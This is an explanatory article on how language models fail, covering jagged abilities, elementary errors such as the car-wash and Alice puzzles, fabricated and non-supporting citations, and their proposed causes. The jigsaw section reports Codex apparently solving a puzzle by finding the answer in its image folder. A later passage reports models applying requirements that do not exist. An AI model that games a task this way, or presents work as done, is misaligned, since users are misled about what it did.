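# How Language Models Fail: Elementary Errors, Invented Citations and Mistakes That Return After Correction

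## What is a failure profile, and why does an error rate not show it?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can write computer code, summarise documents and prove theorems, but they also make mistakes, which are odd mainly because of where they occur. A model can work through a problem that would take a specialist days, yet get a step wrong that most schoolchildren would get right. It can support a claim by citing a paper or court case that does not exist. It can also accept a user's correction, then repeat the same error in different words a paragraph later.

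An error rate measures only how often a system is wrong. A *failure profile* describes which tasks the system gets wrong, how it gets them wrong and how confidently. Two systems with the same error rate can have quite different profiles, and a user needs the profile to decide which answers to check.

### How a language model is made

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for general readers, illustrates this with whole words. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model should give a word such as "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low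 one.

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next word over and over across large collections of web pages, books and transcripts. A separate program compares each prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make that word more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text as it was written, whether or not the text is true.

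Further training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. Karpathy (2025), a founding researcher at OpenAI, describes the usual sequence in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. The model is first tuned on example answers. People then compare several responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. During 2025 the laboratories added a much longer stage, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding puzzles, and is rewarded for correct attempts. Models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back over their own steps. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Karpathy counts OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first demonstration of the method. Metz (2026) notes in *How ‘jagged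 intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that the method works well where an answer is plainly right or wrong and less well in creative writing or philosophy.

Many products also run the model inside a *harness*, software that calls the model repeatedly, checks its output and connects it to tools. Users then see the failure profile of the whole system, which can differ from that of the model alone.

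### Two solvers with the same score

Suppose a test has 50 items that people find easy and 50 that they find hard. Two solvers each get 80 of the 100 right. Solver A misses 20 hard items. Solver B misses 12 easy items and 8 hard ones.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Easy items right | 50 of 50 (100%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Hard items right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
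| Errors found by checking only the hard items | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Someone who knows Solver A's profile can catch all its errors by checking only its answers to hard items. Doing the same with Solver B would catch 8 errors and miss the 12 on easy items. But Solver B would do better on a job made up entirely of hard items, getting 84% right against 60% for Solver A.

But real tasks tend to involve several steps, which makes the difference larger. Suppose a task has one hard step and five easy ones, all of which must be right, and the steps fail independently. Solver A completes the task correctly 60% of the time, and Solver B about 21% (0.84 × 0.76⁵). A user who knew only the 80% score and applied it to each of the six steps would expect 26%, which is far too low for Solver A and somewhat too high for Solver B.

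If Solver B could do the harder parts of a task but still slipped on the easy ones, it would be making *elementary errors*, which are mistakes on a step that a person able to do the rest of the task would almost never get wrong. These errors come from *jaggedness*, which means that a system is expert at some tasks but fails at others that most people find easy. When a solver is jagged, its success on a hard item is poor evidence that it will succeed on an easy one.

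How a solver expresses confidence can also change how much its user has to check. If Solver B attached a warning to its 20 wrong answers and to no others, its user would have 20 items to check, fewer than the 50 that Solver A requires. Solver B would then be easier to work with than Solver A, even though its score and its errors had not changed.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models the user's problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, placing tasks along a line. The AI model has the correct answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error grows with the length of the gap. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Someone who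 can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would be wrong to accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In Gans's full model, the points fall at random, and the gap that contains a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

This is a theoretical argument, and Gans does not use it to measure any actual system. The exaggerated risk also depends on a test that gives every gap equal weight; a benchmark that sampled tasks in the proportions users bring them would not have that bias. But even with a perfectly representative average, the user would not know how reliable the model is on the task at hand, which is what Gans thinks matters.

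### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a working paper of September 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), they randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group employees to do realistic tasks without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI.

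The researchers also picked one task that they judged to lie beyond those abilities, a brand strategy case that combined spreadsheets with interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants were correct 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers properly but missed a clue in the interviews, and consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion. Because this task was selected for its difficulty to the model, the result doesn't show how common such tasks are, only that professionals can fail to notice the boundary within their own line of work. The study's "frontier" also separates tasks where people do better with the model from tasks where they do worse, so it describes people and the model together, not the model alone.

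In *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of July 2024, Karpathy applied the adjective "jagged" to the models themselves. He observed that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but struggled to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. In humans, he wrote, many abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". That correlation lets an employer infer from an engineering degree that an applicant can compare two decimals. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the history of the term, records that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied to point out the earlier term "jagged frontier". Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

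By December 2025 Karpathy was recommending a diagram that showed human intelligence as jagged too, with peaks in different places from those of models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as the human population, however uneven those are. Jaggedness in this sense is a mismatch with what people expect from other people. A failure profile also holds only for a particular model at a particular date. Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone.

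### Three recurring patterns

The best-known failures are elementary errors by systems that can also do expert work. In the summer of 2025, systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Metz recounts, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a software vendor's trial from February 2026, used a car wash as the destination. In a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose walking, according to felix089's summary, *“Car Wash” test with 53 models*. Newer models may well answer differently.

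Invented citations are a form of *hallucination*, fluent output that is false or has no basis in any source. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics from late May to 1 June 2026. Together, the four systems produced acceptable proofs for seven of the problems, but the expert referees also found solutions that cited papers for results the papers do not contain.

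*Recurrence after correction* is the return of an error, in the same or different words, after the model has been told of it. Suppose a user objects that a theorem holds only for finite sets. The model concedes the point and removes the theorem's name, but two steps later in the revised argument it applies the theorem's conclusion to an infinite set. *Self-correction* is a model's revision of its own answer, with or without outside information about what was wrong. Recurrence is one way it can fail. Another is that the model never manages to fix the error. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a harness for open mathematical problems, reports that the system often tried repeatedly to patch one specific flaw in a proof without getting meaningfully closer to a complete solution.

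### Three faults that need three different checks

People use "hallucinated reference" for several faults, and no single check catches them all. One is the *fabricated citation*, a reference to a work, case or theorem that does not exist. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can identify it in minutes by searching a catalogue or a court database.

A *non-supporting citation* is a reference to a real work that does not contain the claim it is cited for. A catalogue search will only confirm that the work exists. To find the error, someone has to read the work and, in a technical field, understand it, since the discrepancy may be slight. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a genuine result but treat it as stronger than it is.

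An *unsupported premise* is a claim the argument depends on, presented as well known, without proof or source. The reader has nothing to look up, and so has to notice that a justification is missing and then supply one or find a counterexample. Referees in the trial by Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly saw solutions that set out the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes with the remark that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false assertion in the middle of a proof can make the whole proof fail even though every later step is locally valid.

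Remedies also differ by fault. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* describes retrieval as the most widely proposed one. Software fetches real documents for the model to draw on, in the hope that a model given the right paper will not make up a wrong one. Retrieval most directly addresses fabricated citations. It does less to ensure that the paper says what the answer needs, and an unsupported premise may not involve a paper at all. The harnesses in the mathematics trial tried to check citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still saw many failures. Nature also reported that the models hallucinated even when explicitly told to check their references. As with the score of 80, a reader can't tell which check to make from a single "hallucination rate" that pools the three faults.

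### What "confident" means

An answer is confident if it is worded as a flat statement, without any hedge and usually with a reason. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a model that advised walking to the car wash because starting the car and finding a spot would take longer. The explanation is brisk and specific, but walking there would leave the car unwashed.

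Such wording need not match any probability inside the model. The model computes a probability for each token, but this is the probability that a piece of text comes next. It is not a direct estimate that the finished claim is true, although the two may be related. *CogBattery* (2026) compared models' stated confidence and token probabilities with human data, using text versions of 13 types of psychological experiment and 54 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's stated confidence does, while their token probabilities did about as well as people. When the test offered a choice of wagers, most models chose the same wager every time. These results may not carry over to a legal brief or a proof, because the tasks were laboratory tasks and the models did not include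 the closed commercial systems that most people use.

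## Which easy tasks do strong models get wrong?

An elementary error is hard to interpret without the exact question, the model and the date, because it may disappear if someone changes a number in the question or tries the next model three months later. The documented cases range from counting letters to assembling jigsaw puzzles. For a few of them, researchers have tested enough to tell whether a model fails on a whole type of task or only on one specific question.

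### Letters and decimals

In July 2024, Karpathy pointed out that models failed at comparing 9.11 with 9.9 and at counting the r's in "barrier". These failures are now mostly gone. The comparison is easy once you write 9.9 as 9.90. Counting letters is harder for a model than it looks, because the model receives tokens rather than separate letters.

Metz reports that many such weaknesses are gone, which is a good reason not to present either error as current. But he did not go through them one by one, so we can't conclude from his report that every model now on sale gets these questions right.

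### Alice's brother

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied a family puzzle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" Assuming all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because the brother's sisters are Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer.

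The researchers then changed only the numbers. In one version, Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, so her brother has five sisters, not four, because Alice is one of them. In another, Alice has 4 brothers and 1 sister, so each brother has two sisters. Both versions use the same two numbers and require a single addition. Yet over 60 attempts at each, the June 2023 release of GPT-4 was almost never right on the first and almost always right on the second. The gap appeared whether the prompt told the model to think carefully or to output only the answer.

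GPT-4 averaged 48% across all four versions of the puzzle, but its accuracy varied from version to version. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other models of the time scored below 40%, and Cohere's Command R+ never got the puzzle right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped on the low-scoring versions, because the most common answer was wrong. The models also tended to give persuasive explanations for their wrong answers.

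Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they could not handle family relations or could not add. They kept the opening sentence and changed the question to "How many girls are there in total?", which also has the answer M + 1. In the version with 4 sisters and 1 brother, the opening is word for word the same. Models that scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well on this question and on two other controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could do each part of the puzzle but could not dependably put the parts together when the question was about the brother.

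The team released the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and scored close to 100% on it, but did badly on a new version that involves both a sister and a brother. In one example, Alice has 3 sisters and her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the model must say how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because she has Bob and his six brothers. The researchers suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into the training data. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original, and its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed poor on the new one. This shows that a leak could produce Claude's pattern of results, but not that one occurred. With only a month between the two releases, the puzzle would have had to enter late in training.

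Reasoning models did better, but most still had scores that varied widely. To avoid puzzles that might have been in the training data, the team tested models on two longer problems and on a version about friends. In the friends version, Alice has, for example, 3 male friends and 6 female friends, everyone is friends with everyone else, and the question is how many female friends a male friend of Alice has. The largest conventional models averaged well below 20% across these problems. Most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with little variation. The researchers could not rule out that those two had trained on the test problems, since OpenAI does not publish its training data.

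The table compares four reasoning models on the friends puzzle and on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 (olympiad level) and MATH-500 (advanced high-school level).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

The last row shows extremely uneven performance. But the newest of the study's core models, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues also name the lack of variety in their puzzles as a key limitation, so a model might have trouble with this pattern and few others.

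### Familiar riddles with a changed line

Models also miss some easy questions made by altering a well-known riddle. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* introduced SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions, and tested OpenAI models from GPT-4 to o3-mini. In one question, a man must get a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat with room for all three, so he needs only one crossing. Two leading reasoning models gave the longer solution to the usual riddle, in which the boat has room for only one of the three and he must cross several times.

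A second question is "Where does Thanksgiving come before Christmas?" The answer is "on the calendar", but the familiar riddle reverses the holidays, and its answer is "in the dictionary". Both o1 and o3-mini got the question wrong. At its higher-effort setting, o3-mini got it right after reasoning for 49 seconds, compared with 34 seconds at the standard setting. Salesforce found that reasoning models improved results by about 30% over the whole set.

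SIMPLE's standard for an easy question is loose, however. Salesforce included a question if it expected at least 10% of high-school students to solve it with a pen, paper and an hour. A question that nine in ten students would fail could therefore qualify, although Salesforce says most are easier than that. The 10% is also Salesforce's expectation, not a score from real students. In one item, the solver must move two matchsticks in a diagram made of punctuation marks, which many adults would find awkward. Failing the river question is a much better example of an elementary error.

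Salesforce knew of only one comparable benchmark, SimpleBench, whose makers keep the questions private. This protects it from the kind of leak that Nezhurina and colleagues suspected, but makes it hard for others to run older models on it and see how scores have changed.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's correct explanation of a concept does not show that it can apply the concept. Teachers usually make this inference about students, assuming for example that a student who explains a haiku properly can recognise one. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that do not rhyme, and then, when asked, says that they do not rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

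They argue that a few exam questions can expose a person's misunderstanding because people misunderstand in consistent ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or not, and the correct interpretation is *f\**. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches *f\** on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches *f\** on the keystone but differs elsewhere. Exams written for people would then be poor evidence of what models understand, because models can misunderstand in ways that people do not.

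To measure this, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example under set conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

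The first of those figures, 0.55, is twice the models' error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models therefore got about 28% of the classifications wrong, which is a large share given that they got 94% of the definitions right.

A second test measured how consistently each model judged its own output. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, and no model in the study failed more.

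The researchers also had models write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade their own answers. The models' grades differed from the expected grade about 31% of the time. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62 and treats the result as a lower bound on potemkins, because in any disagreement either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a single wrong answer or grade may be a slip, since people who understand a concept also sometimes mark their own right answers wrong.

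A more basic objection is that students memorise definitions too. If many people can recite what a Pareto optimum is and then fail to pick one out, a definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by repeating the analysis with stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. The models' performance on further questions improved only modestly. The researchers answered the worry that people might also fail the tasks by giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but people's scores on the same tasks would have been a better answer. Some of the marking is also open to dispute, since the examples of psychological bias were 40 posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting", and even an expert needs judgement to decide whether a post shows a particular bias.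 The study is good evidence that models of early 2025 and before defined concepts much better than they used them, but weaker evidence that no person would show the same gap.

### The car wash

The most famous elementary error of 2026 is telling a user to walk to a car wash. The user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the question leaves this out. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording to a February 2026 social media post by a user called Kévin, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. The repair-shop version that Metz credits to Weeraman seems a little older. In Opper's raw results, Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned getting the car to the wash but still favored walking: "Walking will allow you to easily transport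 your car to the wash".

After the single run in which 42 of 53 models chose walking, felix089 asked every model ten more times. Only five chose driving every time. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator, three were Google's (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and the other two were Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 was right 7 times out of 10, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right, and neither was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success on this question did not follow general ability, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, was right every time.

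Opper had a polling company put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said drive, about the same as GPT-5. More than a quarter got it wrong, so it hardly counts as a question that people almost never miss, though some of them may have clicked without reading. In a study by Li and colleagues, trained volunteers judged 100 scenarios of the same general kind and chose the right action 96.5% of the time when a hidden requirement applied. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team kept only scenarios on which the volunteers largely agreed.

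Results for newer models are mixed. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 1 models*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "Drive" and gave the right reason, but that was a single answer. In a larger undated poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

The rest of the prompt also affects the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six prompts. With no extra instructions, the model never said to drive. It said to drive in 30% of runs when the prompt described the user's car and where it was parked, and in 85% when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding.

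*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same instruction on its own produced 100 right answers out of 100. Inside two longer prompts, of the sort commercial products use, it produced 0 out of 20 with the first and 6 out of 20 with the second. With the second prompt, two responses recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there, four recommended driving without mentioning this, and five mentioned it without recommending driving. The scoring relied on matching phrases, so these small counts are rough, but they suggest that a model can answer this question correctly without considering that the car has to be there.

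A model might say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving is its usual answer to walk-or-drive questions. Li and colleagues designed their study to tell these apart by asking a matching question without the hidden requirement. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. Their CORE-100 benchmark has 100 such pairs. The two questions in each pair differ by a few words at most, and in one pair the only change is from a couch to a lamp. The table shows how often each solver chose the more demanding action, such as driving, when it was needed and when it was not.

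| Solver | When needed | When not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

If a test used only questions like the car wash, its scores would be those in the first column, and Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first. Subtracting the second column from the first measures how far the decision follows the requirement. On that measure, Opus 4.6 ranked fourth of the ten models in the study, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters.

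The team also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models. Distance should not matter, because the car has to be at the car wash. But the models' preference for walking weakened gradually as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its correct answer to the viral question therefore does not show that it understood why the car was needed.

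Models also make errors of the car-wash type more often than similar errors. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a broader set of everyday questions and found that they averaged 84.2% on questions with a hidden requirement. The average fell to 61.5% when the requirement was that a particular object be present, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on those questions.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents harder versions of such tasks in SaliTrap, a July 2026 benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another involves lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. A response passed only if it identified the problem and did not then supply a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight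 models fell below 30%. GPT-5.5 mentioned the problem but still supplied a plan on 21.7% of items, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did so on 44.0%.

### Jigsaw puzzles

Models that handle text well can still do badly with shapes. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, the screenwriter August (2026) describes spending several days in July trying to get OpenAI's Codex 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus 4.8 to solve a jigsaw puzzle. He photographed the pieces, all the right way up, and asked Codex to find just five that fitted together. Codex made a sensible plan but proposed five matches that were not close, some of them physically impossible. August then took new photographs on a clean background with labelled rows and columns. Codex traced the outlines much better from these but still could not fit the pieces together. Claude Fable produced a more sophisticated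 plan, which turned the edge of each piece into a curve and compared the curves numerically. Its matches were better, but many were still impossible.

August then tried a 100-piece Snoopy puzzle with a number on the back of every piece. Claude isolated the pieces perfectly in the photographs but never assembled even the border. Codex also failed to solve a purely digital puzzle with a bullseye pattern, so photography was not the only problem. When asked to describe the finished picture, Codex listed the coloured rings in the right order from the centre outwards, but it kept making mistakes when placing the pieces. This looks a lot like the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues measured between describing a thing and using the description.

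The models sometimes succeeded. Codex solved a 36-piece digital puzzle on its first attempt. It also appeared to solve another, but August asked how and learned that Codex had found the solution in the folder with the images.

August acknowledges that these were one person's informal trials. He also cites a more systematic benchmark from 2025, built from 1,100 images, on which the best models put the pieces in the right order about 30% of the time and people did so more than 90% of the time. In another paper he quotes, models that started near random guessing on the simplest jigsaws became almost perfect after training on them. If the same is true of the big commercial models, they may find jigsaws hard mainly because nobody has trained them on jigsaws yet.

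### What has gone, and what people choose to share

The economist Alex Imas says in Metz's article that "the valleys in the technology are closing," and he expects companies to keep finding and fixing shortcomings. But progress isn't steady. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse on the car-wash question than the earlier GPT-5. SaliTrap and August's jigsaw trials date from July 2026, so they can't show how models released since then would do.

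A fix for one famous question may not help with similar ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the two Alice puzzles showed. A fix can also overcorrect. In the paired test by Li and colleagues, all ten models applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. A user would see this as needless caution, such as advice to drive to the car wash for a gift card, and a screenshot of it would be much less striking than one of a missed requirement.

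The main reason to doubt this whole collection of examples is that people share screenshots of the easy question a chatbot got wrong and not of the hundreds it got right. A viral example proves that an error exists but does not show how common it is. Benchmarks can have the same bias. To build SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues tested each candidate question on a strong model, kept the ones it got wrong and rewrote the ones it got right. They say that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often the failures occur in everyday use, so Claude Opus 4.7's score of 54.8% does not measure how often it gives absurd advice.

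CORE-100 avoids most of this bias. Li and colleagues chose its scenarios from 141 candidates using only human ratings, and fixed each batch before running any model on it. When the hidden requirement applied, the ten models were right 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 9% to 55% on SaliTrap. The models and the marking differ, so the comparison is rough, but selection probably explains a good part of the gap. It doesn't explain all the errors, because nine of the ten models still told the paired questions apart less well than the human raters did, and they often missed the requirement when something had to be brought along, as at the car wash.

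## Why can a model do the hard thing and miss the easy one?

Researchers have proposed several causes for elementary errors, and these don't all apply to the same errors. Miscounting letters and recommending a walk to the car wash, for example, may have unrelated causes.

### Tokens hide letters and digits

Most developers build their tokens with *byte-pair encoding*, an algorithm that learns chunks of words from how often they occur (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). A typical split of "strawberry" is "str", "aw" and "berry". Software turns each piece into a number, so the model receives three numbers and no letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text that the first piece contains one r, the second none and the third two. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o failed on a significant share of 7,790 English words when asked to count the r's in each.

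The same thing can happen to numbers. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, 7869 might become "786" and "9", and nothing in the input marks which digit stands for thousands and which for tens.

Showing a model the letters in a word doesn't reliably fix its mistakes, which suggests that hidden letters are only part of the problem. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment in which models received words one letter at a time. They did no better, and sometimes did worse. That isn't decisive, because a model may handle words badly in a form that was rare in its training data. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) changed the training instead, adding spelling information to the list of numbers that represents each token. The ordinary model counted two r's in "strawberry" and the altered one counted three. The altered model was also better at finding the letter at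 a given position. But neither model could spell a single word backwards, and when asked to reverse "wheat", they tended to write it unchanged.

A model needs both access to the letters and a procedure for working through them. Small models may have no such procedure. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on a letter-counting test, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions regardless of the word.

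Tokens can't explain the Alice puzzle or the car wash, where nobody has to look inside a word.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that because pretraining rewards a model for producing probable text, the model would do better when the right answer is probable text and when people often write about the task, even if neither affects how hard the task is.

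They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12 is rare, but the decoding procedure is the same. Some of the test messages decoded to a sentence with one odd word, such as "I will not give up even for a monument", which a model that drifts towards probable text is likely to end with "moment". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes replaced such sentences with more natural ones. On rarer shifts, their wrong answers were further from the right one and were often well-known sayings. GPT-4 also produced a "decoded" message about the decryption of a cipher, apparently because the instructions had used those words.

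Reasoning models are a good test of this theory because their developers train them for something besides predicting text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model of September 2024. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% when the answer was a highly probable sentence and 47% when the answer was very improbable.

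How common a task was mattered much less for o1-preview than for earlier models. In the first tests, it did about as well on rare versions of tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word, as on common ones. The researchers suspected that the tasks were too easy to show a difference, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was much better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, but its hidden reasoning used far more tokens on the second-letter ones.

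These results fit the theory well, though o1-preview is now two years old. But the theory doesn't explain success on new material. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses solved most of the unpublished mathematics problems they attempted. The theory also doesn't easily explain GPT-4's opposite results on two versions of the Alice puzzle that differ only in their numbers.

### A familiar question with one detail changed

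A model can give the answer to a well-known question when it is asked a different one that looks similar. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 riddles from the internet and 30 altered versions that need no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

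| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 91% of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People's lower score on the original riddles is less informative, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, while most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data.

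To check for memorisation, the team gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version (odds ratios of 1.43 and 0.76, where 1 would mean no link). This is the best evidence that models answer the familiar question instead of the one asked, because a general weakness at riddles would have pushed both scores the same way.

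Another possibility is that the model treats the changed detail as a typo and answers the question the user probably meant. After all, "How is that possible?" is a strange thing to ask about a man who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a test of this idea on 158 school-level problems with subtle changes, which often cut models' scores by more than half. Telling the models that the problem contained no mistakes and that they should answer it exactly as written helped somewhat, but most of the drop remained. The instruction also made them worse at the original problems. Treating changes as typos therefore explains at most part of the errors.

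Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided capture, switching to literal answers on the large majority of altered riddles, while every other model still answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so their figures may overstate how often someone using a reasoning mode would see the error.

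The car wash may be a looser case of capture. Walking is the right answer for most errands 50 metres away, which fits what Li and colleagues found when they varied the distance. But capture explains little about jigsaws, which have no famous solution to recall.

### Training where answers can be checked

Developers can train a model cheaply on tasks that a program can grade. If they put most of their effort there, the model should improve faster at mathematics and code than at work that can't be checked automatically, which would leave its abilities uneven.

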